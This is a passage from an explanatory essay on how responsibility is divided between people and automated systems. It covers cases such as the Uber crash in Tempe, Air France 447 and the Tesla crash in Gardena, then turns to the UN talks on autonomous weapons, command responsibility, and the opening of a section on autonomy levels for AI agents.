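The model also leaves out time. It can assign the same share of responsibility to a person who must approve each action and a person who can only veto it, even though the system waits if the first is distracted and goes ahead if the second is. The rest goes to the machine, which cannot pay damages, so a court would still have to divide that share among the carmaker, its suppliers and anyone else involved.

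The average share cannot describe a single crash, because it depends on how often people and machines take different actions over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other scores how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

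In one example, a machine raises an alarm that is right 72% of the time, but the person's own observation suggests only a 1% chance of a problem. Combining the two gives an 8% chance, so the person ignores the alarm, and there turns out to be a problem. The person supplied 79% of the information, but the decision gets the highest possible score for reasonableness. This is much closer to how negligence works, because it separates a large contribution from a bad decision.

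The reasonableness score still depends on the costs and benefits that the person attaches to each outcome, so a driver who cared more about finding his phone than about the people beside the road could score perfectly for looking down. This would not excuse him under negligence law, where the standard is what a reasonable driver would have done.

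## Finding people who are blamed without having had control

Assigning a driver a percentage of the fault is fair only if someone has also examined the car and the company behind it. After many accidents, the police, the press and the public blame the person nearest the controls before anyone has done that.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for people who take the blame for systems they could barely control. Blaming them protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the person blamed may have made real mistakes.

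One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the part that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

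### Pilots and their autopilots

Elish built on an earlier study that she and Tim Hwang made of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. Courts have consistently upheld this, although software now does most of the flying on many journeys. Elish argues that responsibility has stayed with the pilot even though control has spread across people and machines.

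The rule is sensible as a statement of role-responsibility, because somebody has to have final authority in a cockpit. But it does not show that the pilot could have prevented a particular crash.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing.

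The French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training and responses among the causes. American news coverage focused on the crew. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish blames part of the problem on certification. Under the US standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

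Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after its operators typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known about the fault, and inquiries had been running for months before the story became public. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a widely reported accident. Her evidence is a few well-known cases and their headlines, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

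### A check for conflation

Anyone who suspects that an allocation of blame rests on conflation can test it in three steps:

1. Take the fact that people give as the reason for blaming someone, and decide whether it concerns control, ability, duty or liability.
2. Look for separate evidence of the other three, at the time when the person could still have made a difference.
3. Do the same for everyone else who influenced the outcome, such as the employer, the maker and the regulator.

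The pilots of Flight 447 had formal control because they were at the controls. Their ability to control the aircraft is much more doubtful, and the third step leads to the sensors.

### What the car detected in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

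| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed back to "unknown", now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
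| 1.2 | It changed to "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path, and the software recognised an emergency |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

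The delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. Uber worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this second began. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the software was not designed to brake hard just to make it less severe. Uber had set that maximum at 0.71 g, although police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road.

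### What the driver and the company did

Vasquez's job was to watch the road, keep her hands close to the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap.

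The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez had a duty to watch, formal control of the brakes and, until she looked away, the ability to use them, so blaming her does not depend on conflating the three.

The third step of the check reveals much more. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

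Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, so it knew that this happened. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It could presumably have at least restored the second operator earlier.

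The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that he described the actions of both the software and the driver as symptoms of the company's safety culture.

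An NTSB finding of "probable cause" is not a verdict, and listing the driver first does not mean she is the most guilty. US law even bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### Why only the driver was convicted

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. A county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal liability, as Awad, Levine and colleagues note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

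The prosecutor who cleared Uber gave no detailed public reasons. One reason is probably that the case against Vasquez rested on one video and one set of phone records, while Uber's failures were spread over many decisions by many people. Few of those decisions broke a specific rule. Switching off Volvo's braking system violated no federal safety standard, and Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan for approval before testing.

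Vasquez was convicted of endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Negligent homicide would have required proof that she caused the death. Her conviction therefore establishes that she took a serious risk with other people's safety, but not how much control she had over the outcome or what Uber's share of the responsibility was.

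The plea also left a factual dispute unresolved. Fox News reported that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on her phone while she looked at a messaging app that Uber's employees used. If so, Uber would have partly caused the distraction. But she had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and its records show that she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

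The car's level of automation would not have helped a court much. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, calls the car Level 3, while the NTSB describes it as intended for Level 4. Neither label describes Vasquez's job, which was to supervise a test. The article also raises the question of whether anyone could be expected to react instantly. Nobody could be expected to react instantly to the alarm, but Vasquez's duty to supervise began long before it sounded.

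### The Tesla driver in Gardena

In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, but did not charge Tesla. The case was apparently the first US felony prosecution of a driver over a fatal crash involving a partly automated car sold to the public. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

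At an earlier hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. The data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. The judge found this and the other evidence enough for a trial, which requires much less proof than a conviction.

Neither case produced a ruling on how much control a supervising driver must have. Prosecutors in both cases assumed that the person in the seat was the driver because that person had a duty to watch and could have braked. That is a reasonable starting point for Autopilot, a Level 2 system that was not designed at the time to stop for red lights. A hand on the wheel is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows that the person was touching the controls, not that they were paying attention to the road.

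Riad was a private motorist, whereas Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and was paid to watch. If the two were equally distracted, it would be fair to expect more of her. Her employer could also supervise her far more directly than Tesla could supervise a customer.

### How the public assigns blame

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people take a driver's ability into account. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of five invented stories. In every story, a partly automated car meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately, and the driver fails to prevent a crash. Before the request, the driver had been paying attention, had been distracted by the car's entertainment system, or had let their mind wander, with each kind of distraction lasting either a short or a long time.

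Respondents rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness than attentive ones on a 100-point scale, and linked lower awareness to less ability to take over. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible, although this estimate is imprecise. They did not shift responsibility to the car or its maker, which they rated roughly 65 and 56 points below the driver.

The higher rating for distracted drivers may be justified, because a driver who chooses to read the news has caused their own inability to respond. That reason does not apply to drivers whose minds wandered, since nobody decides to daydream, yet respondents treated them no more leniently. Respondents may not have known how hard it is to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove such a car.

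The study is weaker evidence about how long a distraction lasts, because the published wording gives the supposedly long daydream and the short one the same duration, "a few seconds".

Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in stories where a car shared by a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. They varied whether a human or a machine held each role. When only one driver made a mistake, respondents overwhelmingly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, respondents blamed the human more than the machine.

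| Who was driving when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian | Blame on the machine or its maker (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human as backup | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | 48.5 |

The machine made the same error in the first two rows, so adding a human who also failed lowered its blame by about 16 points. Splitting blame between two drivers does not fully explain this drop, because in another of the experiments a machine scored 68 when its backup was a second machine and 57 when its backup was a human.

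The extra blame for humans was about 17 points in the first two experiments but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative US sample of 2,000 people, who read realistic news articles. The bias therefore seems real but may be quite small among the general public.

### What invented crashes cannot show about courts

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will tend to absolve carmakers when the driver and the car both fail, and that carmakers will then face too little pressure to improve their designs. They recommend top-down safety regulation instead of relying on juries. The verdict in *Benavides* only partly fits their prediction, since the jury assigned the driver the larger share of the blame but did not absolve Tesla.

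The respondents in these studies read a short description alone and were not acting as mock jurors. They heard no arguments from lawyers, no expert explanation of why people lose attention and no instructions from a judge on the law. They did not have to persuade eleven other people, and nobody went to prison or lost money because of their answers. Jurors can also hear about a company's internal decisions, which a short description leaves out. The two criminal cases ended in pleas, so public opinion could have affected them only through the prosecutors or through each side's guess about what a jury would decide.

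The questions also mix different kinds of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility broadly, to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death. A high score for the driver could mean that she should pay, that she was supposed to be watching, or that she was the last person who could have prevented the harm.

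### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

If a person cannot prevent the harm they are supposed to prevent, it is worth asking why they are there. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a human in an automated system may serve:

- correcting the system's errors and biases
- providing a backstop when it fails
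- giving reasons that make its decisions more legitimate
- protecting the dignity of the people it affects
- taking legal liability or blame
- standing in as a sign that human judgement was involved
- slowing the process down
- keeping a human in a job
- linking the system to its users.

Absorbing liability can be a legitimate role. A company may want a named professional who signs off decisions, knows that this carries legal risk, and has the pay, insurance and authority to match. It becomes a problem when a company says someone is there to catch errors but gives them no practical means of doing so, so that all they can do is take the blame.

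The list of roles makes it easier to detect when someone is blamed without having had control, because each role needs different resources. A backstop needs time and a working brake, while someone who gives reasons needs access to the system's reasoning. Uber wanted Vasquez to be a backstop and also to record unusual events on a tablet, which sometimes meant looking away from the road. The NTSB found that combining these jobs increased the demands on the operator, although she was not using the tablet at the time of the crash.

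### The driver who accepted the task

Many respondents in Beckers and colleagues' study would reject much of this sympathy for drivers. They argued that the driver had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required of drivers, and had failed to do what was required. On this view, being poorly able to act at the last moment does not excuse a driver who agreed to stay ready.

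The case against Vasquez is strong. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and looking at a phone for 26 seconds is not an involuntary lapse. Flemisch and colleagues propose that responsibility should not exceed ability, but this rule does not excuse her, since she was able to leave the phone alone.

The argument that a driver agreed to monitor the system is weaker against one whose mind wandered, because agreeing to a task does not make a person able to do it. The NTSB concluded from the research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. A company that tests or sells such systems should know this, but a car buyer may not, even after reading the manual.

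A driver's acceptance also does not reduce what others owe. Blaming one party more does not require blaming another less, so Vasquez could deserve all the blame she received and Uber could still deserve much more than it received. Perhaps people so easily treat blame as a fixed total because compensation has to add up to the victim's loss.

### Warning signs

Each of the following is a reason to go back to the evidence before accepting an allocation of responsibility. None of them proves that the person is innocent, and several apply to Vasquez, who was at fault.

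- An official names a likely culprit before investigators have published the machine's data. Tempe's police chief did this within days, about two months before NTSB's preliminary report described the software's failures.
- The main evidence of control is a title or a rule, like the one that makes a pilot directly responsible for an aircraft.
- The system's warning came too late to use, or pushed the person towards the wrong action. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the stall warning on Flight 447 returned whenever a pilot did the right thing.
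- The organisation had removed other safeguards, as Uber did with Volvo's brakes and the second operator.
- The organisation knew that people failed at the task and kept relying on them. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones.
- Nobody distinguishes a chosen distraction from an involuntary one, which Beckers and colleagues' respondents did not do.
- The maker's blame shrinks because a human was present, although the machine made the same error, as in Awad and colleagues' experiments.
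- Someone cites a guilty plea as proof of control. Neither Vasquez's plea nor Riad's led to a ruling on what the driver could have done.
- The person lacks what they need for every role on Crootof, Kaminski and Price's list except taking the blame.

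## Autonomous weapons: control and accountability in the draft UN rules

Like a driver supervising an automated car, a soldier supervising an autonomous weapon can have a duty to watch but little chance to act. The legal stakes differ because some wrongs in war are international crimes, and the International Criminal Court can convict only people. States have discussed rules for these weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years, and their latest texts cover control and accountability.

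### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to weapons in 2014 and reduced them to five. As with the driving levels, a higher number means less human control.

| Level | Who chooses the target | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
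| 3 | Software chooses a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software chooses a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software chooses a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Level 1 requires the person firing the weapon to know what is happening in the target area at the time, consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt, and be able to call it off quickly. Level 2 can come close to this, but a hurried operator may simply choose the top entry on a ranked list.

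Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is the most debatable, because no attack goes ahead at that level unless a person approves it. He rejects it because of automation bias, which misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. An army could reply that it gives its operators more time and shows them the evidence behind each suggestion. If those measures reduce the bias, time and information matter more than the level number.

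At level 4, the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted. Sharkey's example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

The scale covers only the choice of target, not how long a weapon may search or over what area, although both affect how well people can predict the result. A level 5 weapon that hunts warships for ten minutes on an empty stretch of sea is more predictable than one that searches a city for a week.

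### A strict default with written exceptions

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think no single level of human control suits every weapon. In a 2021 article they proposed strict human control as the default, with internationally agreed exceptions for particular weapons and uses, written as if-then rules. A ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles might need only a human veto, because it defends people against objects and nobody could approve each shot in time. A drone that looks for people in a town would stay under strict human control.

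They give three purposes for human control:

- preventing failures, by having someone who can stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians
- securing accountability, by making sure that someone meets the legal conditions for responsibility if an attack breaks the law
- preserving human moral agency, by keeping decisions about people's lives out of the hands of machines.

One aim is to prevent failures, and another is to ensure that someone can be held accountable at a later trial. The concern for moral agency would remain even if a weapon never made a mistake and a government had promised to compensate every victim.

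Human control can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A person who approves 200 suggested targets in an hour is easy to name afterwards but is unlikely to catch many errors. Such a person provides accountability only as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent. Amoroso and Tamburrini's second purpose, accountability, is therefore safe to pursue only alongside the first, because the person who will answer for an attack also needs the means to prevent it.

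### Judgement instead of control in the US directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed levels. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, including those that an operator can override. Its scope includes Sharkey's levels 4 and 5, and it bans neither. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

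In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US said that the appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It distinguished this judgement from manual control of the weapon. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding when and where to launch a homing missile, then leave the rest to its software.

The distinction is reasonable, since taking manual control away from a tired gunner may make an attack more accurate. But the word "appropriate" gives a commander little guidance before an attack and an investigator little to check afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model is just as flexible about the ship's gun, and has the advantage of requiring anyone who wants less than strict control to cite a written exception.

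In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua dispatch based on Washington Post reporting. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

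### What the December 2025 draft asks of states

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records wording the group had provisionally agreed on. It describes the weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

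Part III bans the use of any such weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. It then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks
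- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself, including through learning
- a timely way to deactivate the weapon, or a mechanism by which it disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Most of these measures are forms of indirect control, in the sense used for cars and ships. A person sets the area and the time limit before launch, and nobody needs to watch the weapon continuously. Only deactivation clearly requires a person to act during the attack, and a self-destruct mechanism is an accepted alternative.

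Part IV extends control over the weapon's whole life, with legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against automation bias. Part V deals with accountability. The wording varies considerably in strength between the parts.

| Part | What states are to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| III | Have human judgement and control suited to the context | "is needed" |
| III | Take the five measures | "should" |
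| IV | Review, test and train | "should" |
| V | Ensure that individuals are accountable | "must" |
| V | Provide clear interfaces, instructions and training | "should" |
| V | Have effective ways to investigate possible violations | "must" |

### Whether part V links control and accountability

The interfaces, instructions and training in part V of the draft look like control measures that belong in another part. Their stated purposes are to promote human responsibility and accountability and to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. Part IV already calls for guidance and training so that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do.

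The overlap between control and accountability mostly reflects a real link. Suppose an operator has learned that a drone sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers, and her screen shows what it is about to hit. She is better able to prevent the mistake, and it is fairer to blame her if she lets the attack proceed, because she can't plead ignorance.

Under the draft, the measures are only meant to "promote" accountability, and there are separate duties to investigate incidents and suppress violations. The draft avoids the mistake of treating her training certificate as proof that she was to blame, or the existence of a manual as proof that the army is accountable.

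A bigger problem is that the draft requires states to ensure that individuals are accountable but only recommends giving them a readable screen and proper training. A government could meet the requirement by punishing an operator it had failed to train or equip properly. If a treaty ever adopts this wording, it would be fairer to make the training compulsory too, or at least to let its absence count as a defence.

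Part V also argues too quickly that people remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The fact that a machine cannot bear responsibility does not show that some person does, which was Sparrow's worry about such weapons. The claim still holds because it covers only people's own decisions. An officer is responsible for launching a drone, but that does not settle whether she is also responsible for everything it then hits.

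Campaigners tie accountability to control more closely than the draft does. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that an operator's working understanding of the weapon is a key part of that control. Requiring control for accountability is plausible when the question is whether to blame an operator for a particular strike. It is wrong in the case of an officer who releases a weapon she knows nobody can control, because the lack of control is what she is to blame for. A state may also owe compensation regardless of whether its officers could control the weapon.

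At the group's last session, Panama's delegate made the related argument that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Clear assignments of control give investigators a starting point by identifying who had a job, but a court would still need evidence that this person did it badly.

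### How the wording changed in 2026

At that session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both nouns.

A disagreement about direct control lay behind the word order. Singapore objected to an Irish suggestion that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene usefully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. Bangladesh worried that "indirect" control could become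 remote or procedural.

The ICRC's position seems the most workable. The ICRC accepts that nobody can veto every shot at a missile, but requires somebody to decide where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. This is also why it insisted that the measures were a minimum, not options. Canada, by contrast, did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

The chair made some cuts himself. According to another United Nations transcript, he told delegates that he had dropped a paragraph against manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

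More cuts came on the last day. 谭 reports that US and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in a closed meeting, with about ten lawyers on each side, while smaller delegations struggled to keep up. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Several provisions they removed resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the US may not have objected to the practices themselves.

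The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed what survived: a description of the weapons, the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. The final version lost its references to:

- design and development
- ethical considerations
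- international law beyond humanitarian law
- predictability and reliability
- explainability and traceability.

These cuts affect control and accountability differently. Predictability lets a commander foresee what a weapon will do. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) tied the predictability requirement to the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. The ban is harder to apply without that requirement. Traceability matters most after an attack, when investigators need to establish who set the limits and what the software did. The report still contains accountability measures, but they will often be hard to apply without traceable records.

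Removing design and development from the draft rules also takes attention away from the people whose control is most indirect. A programmer may have known years before any officer that the system confused buses with troop carriers.

The chair put on record that the group's description of the weapons depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended. In another United Nations transcript, he distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as one enemy formation, from a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. On this reading, a drone told to attack any tank in a valley is an autonomous weapon, while a missile sent against one identified column of tanks appears not to be.

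Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording on control sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. If other governments read it the same way, the report mostly restates duties they already had.

### The November conference

The expert group had asked the convention's review conference to endorse its text and decide the next steps. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that states instead gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

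| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms in preference to treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, leading the treaty's supporters | A legally binding protocol |
| ICRC | Binding rules that preserve meaningful human control |

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but this was not enough under the convention's consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the final night. The wording changed from "protocol" to "instrument", then from "negotiate" to "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

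At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important way to ensure compliance with humanitarian law but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Almost everyone at the Geneva talks accepts some version of the principle, but they disagree about who may define it and check it.

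The ICRC wants rules that go further than the expert group's text. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets after a weapon is launched. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact.

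The mandate leaves open both the content and the legal force of the result, which is hard to reconcile with the Swiss conference president's description of the outcome as a significant step forward. Still, two more years of drafting could produce clearer wording than states have now.

### How command responsibility works

International criminal law already has a rule that joins control, duty and liability. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by their forces under these conditions:

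1. The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces.
2. The forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
3. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit such crimes.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.
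5. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise control properly. Judges have disagreed about how strong this causal link must be.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, so a rank or title isn't enough. The commander's duty arises from that ability, and liability arises from breaching the duty. The prosecution has to prove control, duty and liability separately.

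The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how much a commander's ability to prevent or punish crimes matters. His Congolese troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, but appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country from a distance.

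### A commander whose drone destroys a bus

Suppose a commander orders a drone unit to spend two hours destroying troop carriers in a district. The unit's drone destroys a bus full of civilians. Whether Article 28 applies to the commander depends largely on what the people in the unit did.

| What happened | Command responsibility | Other possible liability |
|---|---|---|
| The operator deliberately aimed the drone at the bus, and the commander knew of the plan and did nothing | Yes | The operator for the war crime |
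| Nobody intended it, but the commander had ignored tests showing that the drone confused buses with troop carriers | Probably not | Military discipline or national criminal law |
| The drone hit one bus, and the commander knowingly let it continue towards others | Not for the drone's actions alone | The commander directly, if intent or knowledge can be proved |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error | No | Perhaps compensation from the state |

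Responsibility is hardest to assign in the second row. The commander had control over the mission, a duty to take precautions and a clear warning. But command responsibility requires a crime by someone else, and a drone cannot commit one because the statute applies only to natural persons. Most of the statute's crimes also require intent and knowledge, which the operator lacked.

A court might try to interpret "forces" to include machines, but this would be difficult because the statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Even if the court accepted the drone as part of the forces, there would still be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

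Prosecutors could charge the commander directly, as the perpetrator of an unlawful attack. They would usually have to show that the commander meant to hit civilians or knew they would be hit in the ordinary course of events, which the court has tended to read as near certainty. A test report of one error in 50 attacks falls well short of near certainty, though it might be ample proof of carelessness. The "should have known" standard would fit this commander far better, but it is part of the rule that requires a guilty subordinate.

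Command responsibility therefore works when a person misuses an autonomous weapon, but largely fails when the weapon goes wrong and its users were careless but meant no harm. Neither the US nor Russia belongs to the International Criminal Court, which further limits the doctrine's practical reach.

Lawmakers could write a parallel rule for weapons. A commander would be liable for a strike on civilians if they had effective control over the weapon's use, should have known of a serious risk, and failed to take reasonable measures. The rule could take its list of reasonable measures from the UN draft, which includes limits on the area, time and targets, and a way to switch the weapon off. The draft currently sets no penalty for failing to take these measures.

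Unlike the original, such a rule would have to cover the decision to launch a weapon without adequate limits, and perhaps the decision to buy it. If liability depended only on the control a commander had during the attack, an army could reduce its officers' exposure by buying weapons that nobody can recall. Some commanders would still have a good excuse, such as a false test report from the manufacturer.

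Criminal punishment is also a poor way to help the passengers' families. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law even where no individual acted wilfully. The families could then receive compensation without a conviction. A state that had to pay would have some reason to choose weapons it can control, though probably less reason in a war it thinks it might lose.

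## AI agents: from autonomy levels to liability

An AI agent is a program that plans a task and carries it out in several steps with software tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. A company that lets an agent order its supplies depends on the limits it chose beforehand, much as a commander does when he launches a drone that nobody can recall, though the company risks money instead of lives.

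Researchers have proposed several autonomy scales for AI agents, some modelled on the levels of driving automation. Courts and lawmakers have mostly dealt with the narrower question of whether a company can escape liability by saying that its AI acted on its own.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

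| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work, and call on the agent or approve its suggestions before it acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the agent's work and take it over at any time |
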